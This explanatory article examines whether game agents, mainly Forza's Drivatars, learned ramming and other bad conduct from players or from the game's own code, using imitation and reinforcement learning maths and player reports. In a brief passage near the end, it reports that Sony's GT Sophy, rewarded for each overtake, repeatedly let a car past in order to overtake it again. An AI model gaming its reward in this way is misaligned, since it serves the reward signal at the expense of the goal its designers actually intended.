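# Game agents that learned bad behaviour from their players

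## How a game character can learn from its players

Some video games have characters that learn from their players. The game may record what players do and build a character that imitates them, or it may let a player change a character's habits through reward and punishment. A few of these characters became known for behaving badly, and one common explanation is that they learned it from people.

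The most recent well-known case is an opponent named bowie knife99 in the racing game Forza Horizon 6. In May 2026, a week after the game's release, Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* described how it "routinely rams and crashes into players". Bowie knife99 is a Drivatar, the Forza series' name for its computer-driven opponents. Drivatars carry real players' names and cars, and in some of the games they learned from those players' driving.

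In Black & White, which Lionhead Studios released in 2001, the player is a god who raises a giant animal called the creature. The player strokes the creature to encourage what it has just done, or slaps it to discourage the behaviour. If the player strokes the creature for eating villagers, it learns to keep eating them.

In fighting games, the character that learns is a ghost, a computer-controlled opponent built from one player's recorded matches, as in Tekken's Ghost Battle mode. If that player won by repeating one attack that is too hard to counter, the ghost may repeat it against every opponent.

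### Imitation learning

Ghosts and the older Drivatars depend on player data, which are records of what players did in a game, such as steering, braking, moves and choices. Imitation learning means training an agent (here, a computer-controlled character) to do what the recorded players did in similar situations. The simplest version is behavioural cloning.

As people play, the game records the situation many times a second, along with the action the player took in it. In a racing game, the situation might consist of the car's speed, its place on the track and the distance to the nearest rival, and the action might consist of the steering angle and the pressure on the throttle and brake. The developers then set up a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action. These probabilities are arbitrary at first. Training gradually adjusts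 the numbers inside the network so that the actions players took become more probable. When someone later plays against the agent, the game feeds the current situation into the rule and carries out an action with a high probability.

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the aim of the training as a formula. Leaving out a division by the number of records, which does not change the answer, it is:

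minimise −Σ log π(a | s)

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action the player took in it, and π(a | s) is the probability that the rule π gives to that action in that situation. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. With the minus sign, each record therefore adds a penalty that is small if the player's action had a high probability under the rule and large if it had a low one. The sign Σ adds up the penalties for all the records.

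Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 Interview* reprints an example from Dan Greenawalt, the game director of Forza Motorsport 5 (2013), in which one car follows another more or less straight and the car in front brakes. Suppose that 300,000 of a million people braked in this situation. If the rule gives braking a probability of 0.1, the average penalty per record, in natural logarithms, is 0.3 × 2.303 + 0.7 × 0.105, or about 0.76. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and reaches its minimum, 0.61, at 0.3. The best-fitting rule therefore brakes in front of a following car as often as the recorded drivers did.

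The car's behaviour on the track also depends on how the game picks each action. If the game picks at random according to the probabilities, the car brakes three times in ten, but if it always picks the most probable action, the car never brakes this way. Always picking the most probable action can therefore remove a minority's bad habit from a character trained on many players. But if a character is trained on one person who brakes this way more often than not, it can end up doing so every time.

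The training formula in behavioural cloning does not measure whether an action was fair, skilful or kind. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) explains that the method needs only recorded situations and actions, without rewards, and that the people who supplied them may have played badly. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), a robotics paper, notes that training fits the rule to all the data equally, including wrong operations. The usual answer is better data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that trained first on the whole collection of human games and then on top-tier games alone. Training only on the top games would have given it fewer examples, and it would have coped less well with new situations. The paper also notes that this procedure resembles the training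 of a language model.

An imitator can also misbehave in ways that no player did. The best-known weakness, described in *Imitation Learning*, is that the agent does poorly in situations missing from its data. Human reaction time causes another problem. Kanervisto (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, trained agents on human play in twelve games and found a mismatch between recorded situations and recorded actions, because players press keys in response to what was on the screen a moment earlier. Contradictory records also cause trouble. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass a slow car on the left and half on the right. A rule that can express only one preferred steering angle, with some spread around it, will settle on the middle and ram the slow car, which every recorded driver avoided.

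### Learning from reward and punishment

Reinforcement learning gives an agent a numerical reward or penalty for each outcome, so that rewarded actions become more frequent. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes the racing agent GT Sophy, which learns from a reward function that the company's researchers designed. In Black & White, the player judges the character's actions by stroking or slapping it.

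The simplest version keeps a value V for each action in each type of situation and corrects it after every reward:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The reward is r, say +1 for a stroke and −1 for a slap. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single lesson moves the value. Take a creature whose value for eating a villager stands at 0.2, with α at 0.1. It eats one and the player strokes it. The new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2), which is 0.28. A slap would have lowered the value to 0.08. Twenty strokes in a row would raise it to about 0.90, and since the agent picks actions with high values more often, eating villagers would by then be a settled habit. (This is the textbook rule. The creature in Black & White used a more elaborate scheme.)

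*Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) contrasts imitation, which shows the agent which action to take, with learning from reward, in which the agent has to explore to find strategies. For bad behaviour, the more important difference is what the player has to do. An imitator can learn ramming only if somebody rams, but a creature that learns from reward can learn to eat villagers from a player who has never harmed one, if it tries this once and the player approves. The player may even teach this by accident, because stroking the creature late may reward whatever it did in the meantime.

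### Three kinds of unwanted conduct

Ramming breaks a norm of fair play. Among human players it is a form of griefing, which means playing to spoil the game for others. Before the release of Forza Motorsport 5, Siliconera asked whether griefers would produce griefing Drivatars. Brian Ekberg, the game's community manager, gave the example of someone who turns round and drives against the traffic. Griefing requires a purpose, which a Drivatar lacks, so strictly the word applies to any player who supplied the driving and not to the car.

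Not every collision is a foul. Sony AI wanted to penalise GT Sophy only for the collisions it caused, but found that norms of sportsmanship "are not precisely defined". They also vary from game to game, so a bump that is an offence in a simulation of circuit racing can be ordinary driving in an arcade game. In their handbook chapter *An Architecture Overview for AI in Racing Games*, Tomlinson and Melder write that some types of game may permit light, controlled contact during overtaking.

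Teaching a creature to be cruel in Black & White, by contrast, breaks no agreement between players, and the game offers cruelty as an option. Computer Graphics World (2001) reported that villagers might worship the player out of love or fear, and that the game would grade the player's choices from good to evil using a system by Richard Evans. A creature that eats villagers because its owner taught it to has learned correctly. Any fault would be a moral one, in what the owner wanted.

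An exploit is a tactic that wins through a weakness in the game's rules or code rather than through the skill its designers wanted to test. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) list several that the studio had just fixed. Players had collected credits by letting the car drive itself while they were away from the controls. In The Eliminator, a competitive mode, some had made themselves impossible to challenge by disabling head-to-head races. A ghost that repeats an exploit has copied a successful tactic that the game allowed, so the opponent's complaint is as much about the game as about the ghost.

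### Where the conduct can come from

A character may behave in any of these ways because it copied player data, because players rewarded the behaviour, or because the game's own code produces it without player input.

Tomlinson and Melder describe a design in which computer drivers can ram players without using any player data. Each driver has a setting for aggression, and a driver with a high value follows other cars more closely and needs less room to overtake. Designers shape the story of a race through a scripting system called the "race choreographer". Tomlinson and Melder list "try to collide with the player" among the events it might trigger.

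A studio can train a character without using players, so showing that a character learned does not show that it learned from players. In *Forza Motorsport’s New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*, Esaki (2023) announced that the Drivatars in that year's Forza Motorsport used machine learning and that the system "no longer replicates the driving behavior of your friends". The computer found its fastest line by driving each track 26,000 times. If such a car drove badly, the behaviour would be learned in the technical sense, but it would count as coming from the game's own code rather than from players.

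These sources look alike on the screen. Each produces steering, throttle and braking, and Tomlinson and Melder recommend that the computer driver control the car through the same interface as a human. The name above the car is also poor evidence of the source. Gould writes in *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised by the plague* that many Drivatars in the game have names based on players, developers or influential accounts. Forza Motorsport kept using the cars and customisations of a player's friends after it had stopped copying their driving.

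Observers of the same clips disagree about whether bowie knife99, an aggressive car in Forza Horizon 6, learned its driving from a real player. Smith (2026), in *Forza Horizon 6 Players Are Being Tormented By An Aggressive Driver Online*, describes the car as the Drivatar of a real player whose habits the game had recorded, but says there is "no real way of knowing for sure" who that is. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* says the car "seems to be a Playground Games creation", added to fill the grid when there are too few real players' Drivatars. Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System*, an unsigned summary and the weakest of these sources, states that the game's opponents use players' names but are not based on human data. None of the three cites training records or a statement from the studio about this car.

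Even the claim that bowie knife99 rams more than other Drivatars rests on clips and posts. One player quoted by Windows Central lost a long scoring run to "some AI driver" and then looked to see who it was. Once a driver is notorious, people notice and share its collisions and forget those of other cars, and none of these articles reports collisions per race. To find the source of the ramming, someone would have to examine what went into the training, or test whether the Drivatar changes when the player drives differently or whether the ramming stops when the player data is removed.

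Such tests are possible in only a few games, because most shipped games do not learn from their players. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) illustrates the normal practice with the soldiers of Half-Life and the monster of Alien: Isolation, which follow rules that programmers and designers wrote for each situation. Most racing games do not learn from their players either. Tomlinson and Melder report that designers usually begin by drawing the racing line, the path a car is meant to follow, by hand, and that where automated learning then improves the line, the result is usually judged by lap time and not by likeness to any player. Microsoft advertised the Drivatar as a departure from this, and Xbox's *Forza Horizon 2* contrasted it with the "standard and time-tested form of artificial intelligence" in other racing games. AI and Games counts the Drivatar, which dates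 back to 2005, among the industry's longest-running uses of machine learning, so much of the evidence on badly behaved imitators comes from this one series.

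## The view that Forza's opponents copied dirty drivers

The simplest explanation for a Drivatar that rams is that the player it is named after also rams. For years this was close to the official account of how the cars worked. Xbox Wire's *How “Forza Motorsport 5” is Defining New Generation Racing* (2013) told players that if they drove aggressively, their Drivatars would race "the same exact way" in other people's games. Ten years later Chris Esaki, the creative director of a new Forza Motorsport, said his studio, Turn 10, had stopped copying its players because of bad driving. He said in a livestream that if someone was "driving like a little hooligan", it would "come through into the game" (Gamer Matters, *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive*).

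How much ramming the Drivatars could have picked up by copying players depends on the data they learned from, which changed a great deal between the first game in 2005 and Forza Horizon 4 in 2018.

### Drivatars on a single console

Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed the Drivatar for the first Forza Motorsport. According to Ralf Herbrich in *Computer Gaming*, the aim was to create human-like opponents. Players could train a driver of their own, and the same underlying model controlled all the computer's cars in the Arcade and Career modes.

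Tommy Thompson's article for AI and Games describes this model as a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary neural network has one set of internal numbers and gives one answer for each stretch of track, while a Bayesian one has several sets, each with a probability. The game runs the network several times with different sets, and each run produces a steering angle, an amount of throttle and a confidence value. Confidence is higher for behaviour that appears often in the player's recorded laps, and the game uses the steering and throttle from the run with the highest confidence. If a player took a corner tight on seven laps and wide on three, the Drivatar would take it tight.

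In the first four Forza Motorsport games (2005 to 2011), computer-controlled opponents had almost no way to pick up a stranger's bad driving. The console trained the player's Drivatar on its own hard drive, and the Drivatar stayed there unless the player copied it to a memory unit. The developers trained the other opponents and shipped them on the disc. Dan Greenawalt of Turn 10 later compared the original Drivatar to a Tamagotchi, the pocket-sized virtual pet. Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* explains that only its owner could affect it.

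The early Drivatars also learned mainly about the track. Microsoft's (2011) slides on machine learning in games show a computer driver as a set of separate boxes. The learning system fed the model of the racing line, another box handled "vehicle interaction and racing strategy", and a third was the controller. A player's habits could therefore change the car's path. But ramming someone on purpose depends on where the other car is, and the learned part of this design did not deal with other cars. Opponents that rammed players in the early games probably did not learn to do so from dirty drivers.

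### Data from every connected player

Forza Motorsport 5, released with the Xbox One in November 2013, removed both obstacles. Consoles now sent driving data to Microsoft's servers, which turned it into a profile that could represent the player on other people's consoles. Greenawalt told VentureBeat, in an interview quoted in Kill Screen, that each upload recorded "where the other cars were and what your car did". A system needs this information to copy ramming, because steering data alone could not distinguish a sharp left turn on an empty road from the same turn made into a car alongside.

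The amount of data also grew. About 400 people, including playtesters, had trained the system before the release, and Greenawalt expected a million afterwards. Siliconera reported that new players first raced against Drivatars trained by Turn 10's staff and some members of the community, then downloaded a new set made by other players. In the interview reprinted by Operation Sports, Greenawalt predicted that it would be "a different game" within a month.

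Each car now drew on its owner's driving and on everybody else's. Xbox described opponents that learned by observing their creators, within a system that gained complexity from studying the whole population. Greenawalt gave the example of 300,000 players in a million braking in front of a following car. The system could record that people did this on certain tracks, in certain cars, with the other cars in certain positions, and more or less often against friends, without identifying the trick or the reason for it. The whole population's driving supplied the possible moves, but Greenawalt added that a Drivatar could use this one only if its own player had trained it to do so.

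The best case for the copying view is that Drivatars could pick up ramming without anyone at Turn 10 programming or wanting it. If enough people ram, ramming enters the stock of moves, and the Drivatars of people who ram often start to use it. Greenawalt denied that the studio had trained the cars to run into people, but in the same interview, which ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* quotes, he said that the racing "was trained by real people - it's not programmed by us". He said the Drivatars had learned how and where to cut corners, for example, because people cut them. He meant this as a compliment to fast drivers, but a system that can learn where people cut corners might also learn where they push each other off.

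In 2014, Xbox cited differences in driving style as evidence of how lifelike Drivatars were, mentioning that some "may even use your car to bounce off of in tight turns". For Forza Horizon 2, the open-world game of that year, the system put more weight on a player's aggression and willingness to take shortcuts than on precise braking. The cars in that game also began to find cross-country shortcuts themselves, so a Drivatar could apply its owner's general taste for risk in places where the owner had never taken a shortcut.

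### One habitual rammer and the crowd

A game that always picks the most likely action would never reproduce the braking of Greenawalt's 300,000 players, unless braking was common in some particular situation. Suppose that 400,000 of the million players were racing a friend and 60% of them braked, while only 10% of the other 600,000 did. The total would still be 300,000, made up of 240,000 players racing friends and 60,000 others. A system that distinguishes friends from strangers, as Greenawalt said his did, and always picks the most likely action would then brake in front of a friend every time.

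It also matters whether the game trains one model on everybody or a separate model on each driver. Imagine 100 drivers who each get ten chances to ram a rival. Ten of them ram on eight of their chances, and the other 90 never ram. That makes 80 rams in 1,000 chances, or 8%. If 100 computer-driven cars then get ten chances each, the results are as follows.

| What drives the cars | Rams in 1,000 chances | Cars that ram |
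|---|---|---|
| The human drivers themselves | 80 | 10 |
| One model of the crowd, picking at random by probability | about 80 | any of the 100 |
| One model of the crowd, picking the likeliest action | 0 | none |
| A model of each driver, picking at random by probability | about 80 | the rammers' 10 |
| A model of each driver, picking the likeliest action | 100 | the rammers' 10 |

If the game uses one model of all the players and samples actions from it at random, the ramming of ten people spreads to the whole field. Each car rams only 8% of the time, but over ten chances more than half of the cars will ram at least once, including cars named after players who never do. If the game models each driver separately, only the copies of the rammers ram. If it also always picks the likeliest action, those copies are worse than the originals, because they ram at every chance while the human rammers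 let two in ten pass. The same rule would turn a driver who rams three times in ten into a Drivatar that never rams.

The sources differ slightly on how the early games made their choices. Thompson describes a system that chose the answer with the highest confidence. Microsoft's slides describe one that prepared several racing lines before the race and switched between them to add variety, which is closer to picking at random. Thompson's account is also not independent of Microsoft, since AI and Games lists as its sources Microsoft's research pages, a 2015 talk by Jeffrey Schlimmer on Drivatars and several interviews with Greenawalt.

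From 2013 the Drivatars were at least partly modelled on individual players, and Turn 10 expected them to reflect a player's usual driving more than single incidents. Brian Ekberg, the community manager, told Siliconera that a bad race "here and there" would not make someone's Drivatar a terrible driver, since its ability rose and fell with the player's. He was talking about skill, but if the same held for manners, one evening of ramming would have had little effect, and a Drivatar would have become a dirty driver only if its owner usually drove that way.

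Even a small number of such owners could have spoiled a large number of races. Suppose that 10% of drivers ram habitually, that each has a faithful Drivatar, and that the game fills a race with 11 opponents drawn at random. The chance that none of the 11 is a rammer is 0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times, or 0.31. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 0.69

So 69% of races would include at least one rammer, even though nine in ten drivers are clean. Someone who ran three races in an evening would have a 97% chance of meeting at least one. With a full grid of 24 cars, which Forza Motorsport 7 allowed, the chance in a single race would be 91%. If only 3% of drivers rammed, a race against 11 opponents would still include at least one rammer 28% of the time.

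The 10% is an assumption, and the draw was not really random, because the game favoured a player's friends. A player with one reckless friend might meet the same bad Drivatar night after night, while a player with careful friends might rarely meet one. The calculation shows that frequent complaints are compatible with a mostly well-behaved population. It does not show that the rammers learned from anyone, because the result would be the same if designers had given one car in ten a high aggression setting.

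### Why Turn 10 said it removed the data

The best evidence for the copying view is Esaki's explanation, because Turn 10 had both the data and the code. In the July 2023 livestream, Esaki described what happened when players crashed into other cars: "All of a sudden you're now racing with unsafe drivers." He said the studio had "ripped it all out". Wccftech, reporting on the same stream, wrote that the old system had reproduced unsafe drivers' behaviour in other people's races.

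Gamer Matters added that the data might have been so bad because earlier Forza Motorsport games had imposed few consequences for cutting corners or knocking people off the track, and many players did both. It took the games' "Limit Aggression" option as a sign that the Drivatars had picked up these habits. The option does suggest that Turn 10 knew some players found the cars too aggressive, but a studio would want the same option if the aggression came from its own programming.

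Esaki had little obvious reason to invent the fault, since he was admitting that a feature the series had advertised since 2005 could make races worse. But he was also promoting its replacement, and a story about hooligans helps with that. He gave no figures for how many Drivatars had turned out unsafe or how often they hit people. Turn 10 also wanted faster opponents. Esaki stressed repeatedly that the new cars would be faster without cheating, and a studio that wants very fast opponents has reason to stop imitating ordinary players even if all of them are polite. His statement is good evidence that Turn 10 believed Drivatars had picked up bad driving from players, but it doesn't establish how much of the ramming was learned that way.

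### What players noticed

Players' stories fit the copying view, but they are anecdotes. Ctrl.blog's *Forza’s social interactions with your friends’ clones are a bit creepy* describes a friend's Drivatar that rammed the writer so often that he temporarily removed the friend from his friends list. When he complained, the friend had no idea what he was talking about. One would expect that reaction if the Drivatar had copied the friend, who could not see what it did in other people's games, but also if the friend drove well and the car's behaviour had nothing to do with him. The writer does not say how the friend drove.

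Digitally Downloaded's reviewer of Forza Horizon 2 wrote that friends who liked to take risks on turns had Drivatars that drove more aggressively. But the reviewer could see whose name was on each car, and someone who already thinks of a friend as reckless will readily see recklessness in that friend's Drivatar.

A comment in *Drivatar tech and behavior*, a thread on the official Forza forum, is more informative because the player's expectation failed. His nephew was a rammer, and whenever he saw the nephew's name above a car, he knew that it "should ram me the first chance it gets". It didn't, and he wrote that the Drivatar had "all the sharp edges of the character sanded off". One case cannot refute the copying view, since the nephew may have rammed only his uncle, or Turn 10's limits on what the system could record may have removed the worst of his driving. But it does count against the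 promise that an aggressive driver's Drivatar would race in exactly the same way.

Steve Wright, who reviewed Forza Horizon 2 for the site Stevivor, had been delighted with Forza Motorsport 5 at its launch, but later its Drivatars made his friends seem like people "who wanted to run me off the road". In Horizon 2 the same friends' Drivatars drove less aggressively, and Wright wondered whether they simply had not yet learned how badly everyone drove. If the behaviour came from players, Drivatars should have got worse in the weeks after a release, as data from ordinary players built up. Horizon 2 would have been an especially good place to look for this, because it awarded style points for sideswiping, which gave even players who didn't want to annoy anyone a reason to cause collisions that the system could learn from. Wright wrote his review at release, too early to see whether the cars changed.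 Their milder driving could equally have come from different programming in the new game.

By 2023 some players assumed that the ramming had come from player data, but still regretted losing that data. In *Forza Monthly livestream July 17*, another thread on the official forum, one of them wished that Turn 10 had kept some of the players' input and softened it so that the cars "don't become rammers".

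### How much of a driver a Drivatar could copy

Thompson explains that Forza already had an AI controller that could take any car along the racing line with the right speed and steering. A Drivatar only adjusted this controller to make it drive more like a particular person. Forza Motorsport 7 (2017) left little room for such adjustments. According to TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport*, its opponents had only three lines around each circuit, all drawn by hand. They could use only full throttle or none, and they imitated gradual braking by tapping the brakes on and off. TechRadar concluded that these cars could not race as its readers did.

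A car with such crude controls could not reproduce the way a particular player leaned on a rival in a particular corner. It could still differ from other cars in how late it braked, how close it came to others and how much contact it allowed. Xbox's emphasis on aggression and shortcuts in Horizon 2 is consistent with this. This supports a weaker version of the copying view, in which players' data made some Drivatars more aggressive than others, but Turn 10's driving code determined what an aggressive car did when somebody was in its way.

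## The view that the ramming came from the game's own driving code

Nine days before *Forza Motorsport 5* was released, Turn 10's Dan Greenawalt denied that the studio had taught its cars to hit players. "We didn't train it to run into you," he said in an interview quoted in GamingBolt's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatar Won't Emulate Cheaters, Divided into Seven Difficulty Levels* (2013). He said the collisions usually happened when a player cut in front of a Drivatar and slammed on the brakes. The Drivatar hit them, he said, because it had "real human reaction times" and drove with the game's real physics.

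The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a player cuts in 5 metres ahead of a Drivatar, with both cars at 180 km/h, and brakes to 80 km/h for a corner, losing 27.8 metres per second. If the Drivatar brakes just as hard but starts a quarter of a second later, it closes the gap by 27.8 × 0.25, or about 6.9 metres, and runs into the back of the player even if it has learned no aggression from players.

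This explains why players get hit from behind in braking zones and why they are sincerely angry about it. It doesn't explain why cars hit players from the side or push them off the track. Greenawalt was also speaking before the game had learned from ordinary buyers, and he was denying that the ramming was intended. He told Operation Sports that the system could learn to brake in front of a following car without anyone at Turn 10 teaching it to, and it might have learned to ram in the same way.

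His reply also concedes that the code has some influence, since programmers decide how quickly a computer-driven car reacts and how much room it leaves. Tomlinson and Melder suggest that the code for one such car may check directly whether another is about to turn. It can't check what a human player is about to do, so a car that avoids other computer-driven cars could still run into the player.

### Hitting someone by following a line

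The controller underneath a Drivatar has to keep the car on its racing line. A very simple one could set the steering like this:

steering towards the line = k × distance from the line

The number k sets how sharply the car corrects itself. The formula doesn't include other cars. If the line is 3 metres to the left and a player is driving in between, the car turns left into the player. The collision stops it from reaching the line, so it keeps steering left.

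Many controllers also add up the distance over time and steer harder the longer it lasts. On an empty road, this corrects a small, persistent drift. When a player's car is in the way, it makes the push stronger. In *FM7 Drivatar Behavior Still Worst I've Ever Seen*, a thread on the official forum about Forza Motorsport 7, one player complained that cars which had shoved him off the track would "just keep pushing and pushing". A controller of this kind would produce this seemingly malicious behaviour even without a setting for aggression. Another player in the thread proposed that a car that detects contact at its side should hold its position and stop pushing for its preferred line, a remedy that fits this explanation.

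Racing games normally have code to prevent this. Tomlinson and Melder describe a separate system for avoiding collisions, which plans a route around distant obstacles and makes small, quick adjustments for near ones. The controller must combine its instructions with those for following the line. If following the line requires three units of steering to the left and avoiding the player requires two to the right, a controller that adds them will still turn one unit left, into the player. Tomlinson and Melder also advise that a car should stop blocking when doing so endangers an opponent, and that a car that has spun should stay put until the road behind is clear. If a studio leaves out either rule, its cars will force people off the track or pull out in front of them.

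Corners make the problem worse because the paths converge there. The fastest way through a bend usually starts at the outside of the track and cuts across to the inside, so a player who is already on the inside is where the other cars are about to go. Forza Motorsport 7 had only three lines per circuit, so a full grid would put an average of eight cars on each. According to Top Gear's *Artificial intelligence might doom us, but it's making racing games better* (2023), the computer's cars in older racing games left their line only when a player forced them off it, then returned to it as quickly as possible.

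Phil Iwaniuk wrote in PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff, the AI is what makes Forza Motorsport* that the cars in Forza Motorsport 7 were slow and predictable and "didn't mess up". This is hard to reconcile with the pile-ups that forum players describe, but a predictable car can still hit a player who doesn't know where it is going. One player in the forum thread had raced cleanly for months by staying out of the cars' lines, until they began ramming him in braking zones as well.

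The best evidence that line-following causes collisions in Forza comes from the studio. Turn 10's *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) is about a game that no longer copied its players' driving. It lists collisions and "awkward mergers" by cars returning to the ideal line among the faults the studio wanted to reduce. In July 2026, Playground Games released an update for Forza Horizon 6 to reduce "excessive AI collisions on corner entries". One would expect line-following to cause collisions there, but the release notes don't give a cause.

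### What the aggression setting might do

Forza Support's *Difficulty Assists and Drivatars*, a help page credited to Manteomax, says that switching off the "Limit Aggression" option lets Drivatars behave "as they've learned", while switching it on prevents them from blocking or sideswiping. If that is accurate, it counts against the view that the ramming came from the game's own driving code, because it implies that the cars had learned to block and sideswipe and that the option stopped them from doing so.

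Players who tried the option disagreed about its effect. In *Limit aggression*, a thread about Forza Motorsport 6, one player had hoped it would calm the crowded first corners but saw no difference there. Another found the cars somewhat milder but still prone to ramming, and wrote that they "tend to act mostly the same", all following the braking line. The player who started the Forza Motorsport 7 thread found the cars equally bad with the option on or off. Another player in that thread switched it off, started 14th of 24 at Silverstone and finished fourth with one light contact, which he thought was mostly his own fault.

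The option may have suppressed deliberate moves against other cars without improving the controller's poor avoidance, which would fit most of these reports. Players who were hit mainly by cars following the racing line would then notice little change. The option may also have done almost nothing, or people may have driven more carefully after switching it. None of these players counted collisions over a series of races with the same car, track and opponents. A simple check would be to park across the racing line and count how many cars hit the parked car with the option on and off. A parked car isn't competing for position, so hits on it would point to poor avoidance.

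### Copying that creates collisions nobody showed

Player data can also cause collisions when every player drives cleanly. Take the case of drivers who pass a slow car on either side. Suppose that the cars are 1.8 metres wide and that players pass with 2 metres between the centres of the two cars, which leaves a gap of 20 centimetres. Half of them pass on the left and half on the right. A model has to choose a single position x, measured in metres to the right of the slow car's centre, and training minimises the average squared difference between x and what the players did:

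½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

The error is smallest, at 4, when x is 0, which is straight into the back of the slow car. If the model passed on the right, as half the players did, the error would be 8, so the penalty for a safe pass would be twice the penalty for the crash. An uneven split doesn't help much. If 90% of the players pass on the left, the average position is 1.6 metres to the left, and the cars still collide.

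This illustrates a known weakness of training by squared error and is not a finding about Forza. The first Drivatars may well have avoided it, because choosing the suggestion with the highest confidence would tend to commit the car to one side.

Small mistakes cause a different problem. One mistake can carry an imitator into a situation missing from its data, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast this can grow. Suppose the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations it learned from, and that each step of a run can cost at most 1, for instance because the car is off the track. Over T steps, the imitator's total cost can exceed the human's by up to:

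εT²

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the expected loss is 0.001 × 100², or 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any step and can spoil all the steps after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at the number of steps, since the loss cannot be larger than that. At the same error rate, the bound reaches this cap at 1,000 steps, so in the worst case the whole run could be lost, though a typical run may go much better.

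*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The researchers trained a program to steer a kart from a human expert's laps, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. More laps from the expert didn't reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the expert recovering from a mistake. The researchers then let the program drive, recorded how the expert would have steered in the same situations, and added these records to the training data. They repeated this, and after 15 rounds the program no longer fell off.

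In a crowded race, a single bump could easily put a Drivatar in a situation that its owner's data didn't cover. AI and Games reports that the early versions handled unfamiliar situations badly. But a Drivatar only adjusted a controller that could already drive the track, so a small error would be less likely to grow until the car left the road. The controller would steer the car back to the racing line and might hit any car in between.

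### Drivatars that did not resemble their owners

Many players said they didn't recognise their own driving in the cars that carried their names, though they should have if the ramming came from them. In *Retrain Drivatar*, a thread on the official forum, a member of a group of friends reported that the game showed their Drivatars as 60% to 85% synchronised with them, yet "none of our drivatars drive anything like we do". Another player complained that the Drivatar of someone he knew of drove "like a maniac", constantly tried to take him out, and was nothing like the man himself.

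A Forza Horizon 3 player, writing in *Drivatar aggression aka how to understand their inner workings*, went further and suspected that the game assigned Drivatars' names at random. The player based this on close to 100 races, by their own estimate, on Goliath, a very long circuit. Another post in the thread describes a friend's Drivatar that followed the writer closely for six laps without a mistake, then could hardly stay on the road in the next race. If the names were random, a car's recklessness would not be evidence of how the person it was named after drove. But that post describes differences in speed and skill, which the game may have varied to keep races close, and another player in the thread had friends who reported the opposite.

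The nephew who rammed other cars had a tame Drivatar, which is the opposite mismatch, and one of Turn 10's rules could explain it. *AI and Games how Drivatars work*, cormack12's forum summary of Tommy Thompson's video, lists smashing into players on corners instead of braking among the behaviours that the studio disallowed. If that rule worked, the hits that players kept taking in corners must have had another source. The rule may not have worked everywhere, since Xbox was still advertising in 2014 that a Drivatar might bounce off other cars in tight turns.

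Turn 10 could also adjust the cars' traffic behaviour without waiting for its players to drive better. *7/1/2014 Content Update Notes* (2014) announced "improvements to Drivatar traffic behavior" in Forza Motorsport 5, drawing on the studio's work on Forza Horizon 2. The announcement doesn't explain whether Turn 10 rewrote code or retrained the Drivatars. One player in the *Retrain Drivatar* thread believed that an update had made the cars imitate people less and drive more like the old computer opponents. Another replied that the cars had never imitated anyone.

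### What should happen without player data

The explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if a studio removed the player data and changed nothing else.

| Source of the ramming | Expected effect of removing player data |
|---|---|
| Drivatars copy aggressive players | Ramming falls sharply, and cars with different names become equally aggressive |
| Copying goes wrong, as in the averaging example | Ramming falls sharply, even if the players had all driven cleanly |
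| The controller steers for its line through other cars | Ramming stays about the same, mostly at corners and where cars return to the line |
| Players brake in front of cars with human reaction times | Hits from behind stay about the same |

If more than one of these causes contributed, ramming would fall only partly. Even a sharp fall would not prove that players had taught the cars to ram, because removing the data would also remove any errors the cars made in copying the players. Telling the two apart would require checking the players' recorded driving for ramming.

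When Turn 10 stopped copying players, it also introduced a new controller and new driving lines, so a fall in ramming could be due to better code. New training can also create faults. Top Gear reports that Sony's GT Sophy, which earned a reward for each overtake, at one stage kept letting the same car back past so it could overtake again. If the ramming continued after the change, that would at least show that Forza's cars could ram people without having learned it from a player.

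## What happened when Forza stopped using player data

In October 2023, Turn 10 released a Forza Motorsport whose cars no longer copied anyone's driving, but players still complained about aggressive opponents. The studio acknowledged the problem and was still working on it a year and a half later. Forza's opponents could therefore drive badly without learning it from players. It is harder to tell how much of the older cars' ramming came from players, because Turn 10 changed almost everything else about the cars at the same time.

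### How the 2023 cars learned to drive

Dan Greenawalt, by then Forza's general manager, described the new system in a magazine preview carried by Readly (2023). Turn 10 used machine learning to train the controller on every car with every upgrade, in wet and dry conditions. A separate program, which Greenawalt called an optimiser, worked out the lines for the controller to follow. According to Esaki, each line included a path, braking points, and target speeds for entering and leaving a corner. The computer drove 26,000 laps on each track, which TechRadar equated to about a month of non-stop driving.

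All this training happened before the game went on sale. Greenawalt said that machine learning did not handle "the moment-to-moment decisions of the Drivatar", so the cars could not learn ramming or any other habit from the people racing against them. Their behaviour would change only if Turn 10 issued an update.

People still had some influence on the cars. Turn 10 Studios asked sim racers, professional drivers and racers on its own staff whether the cars were fast and skilful enough. But these people only gave opinions about the result, and the cars did not copy their driving.

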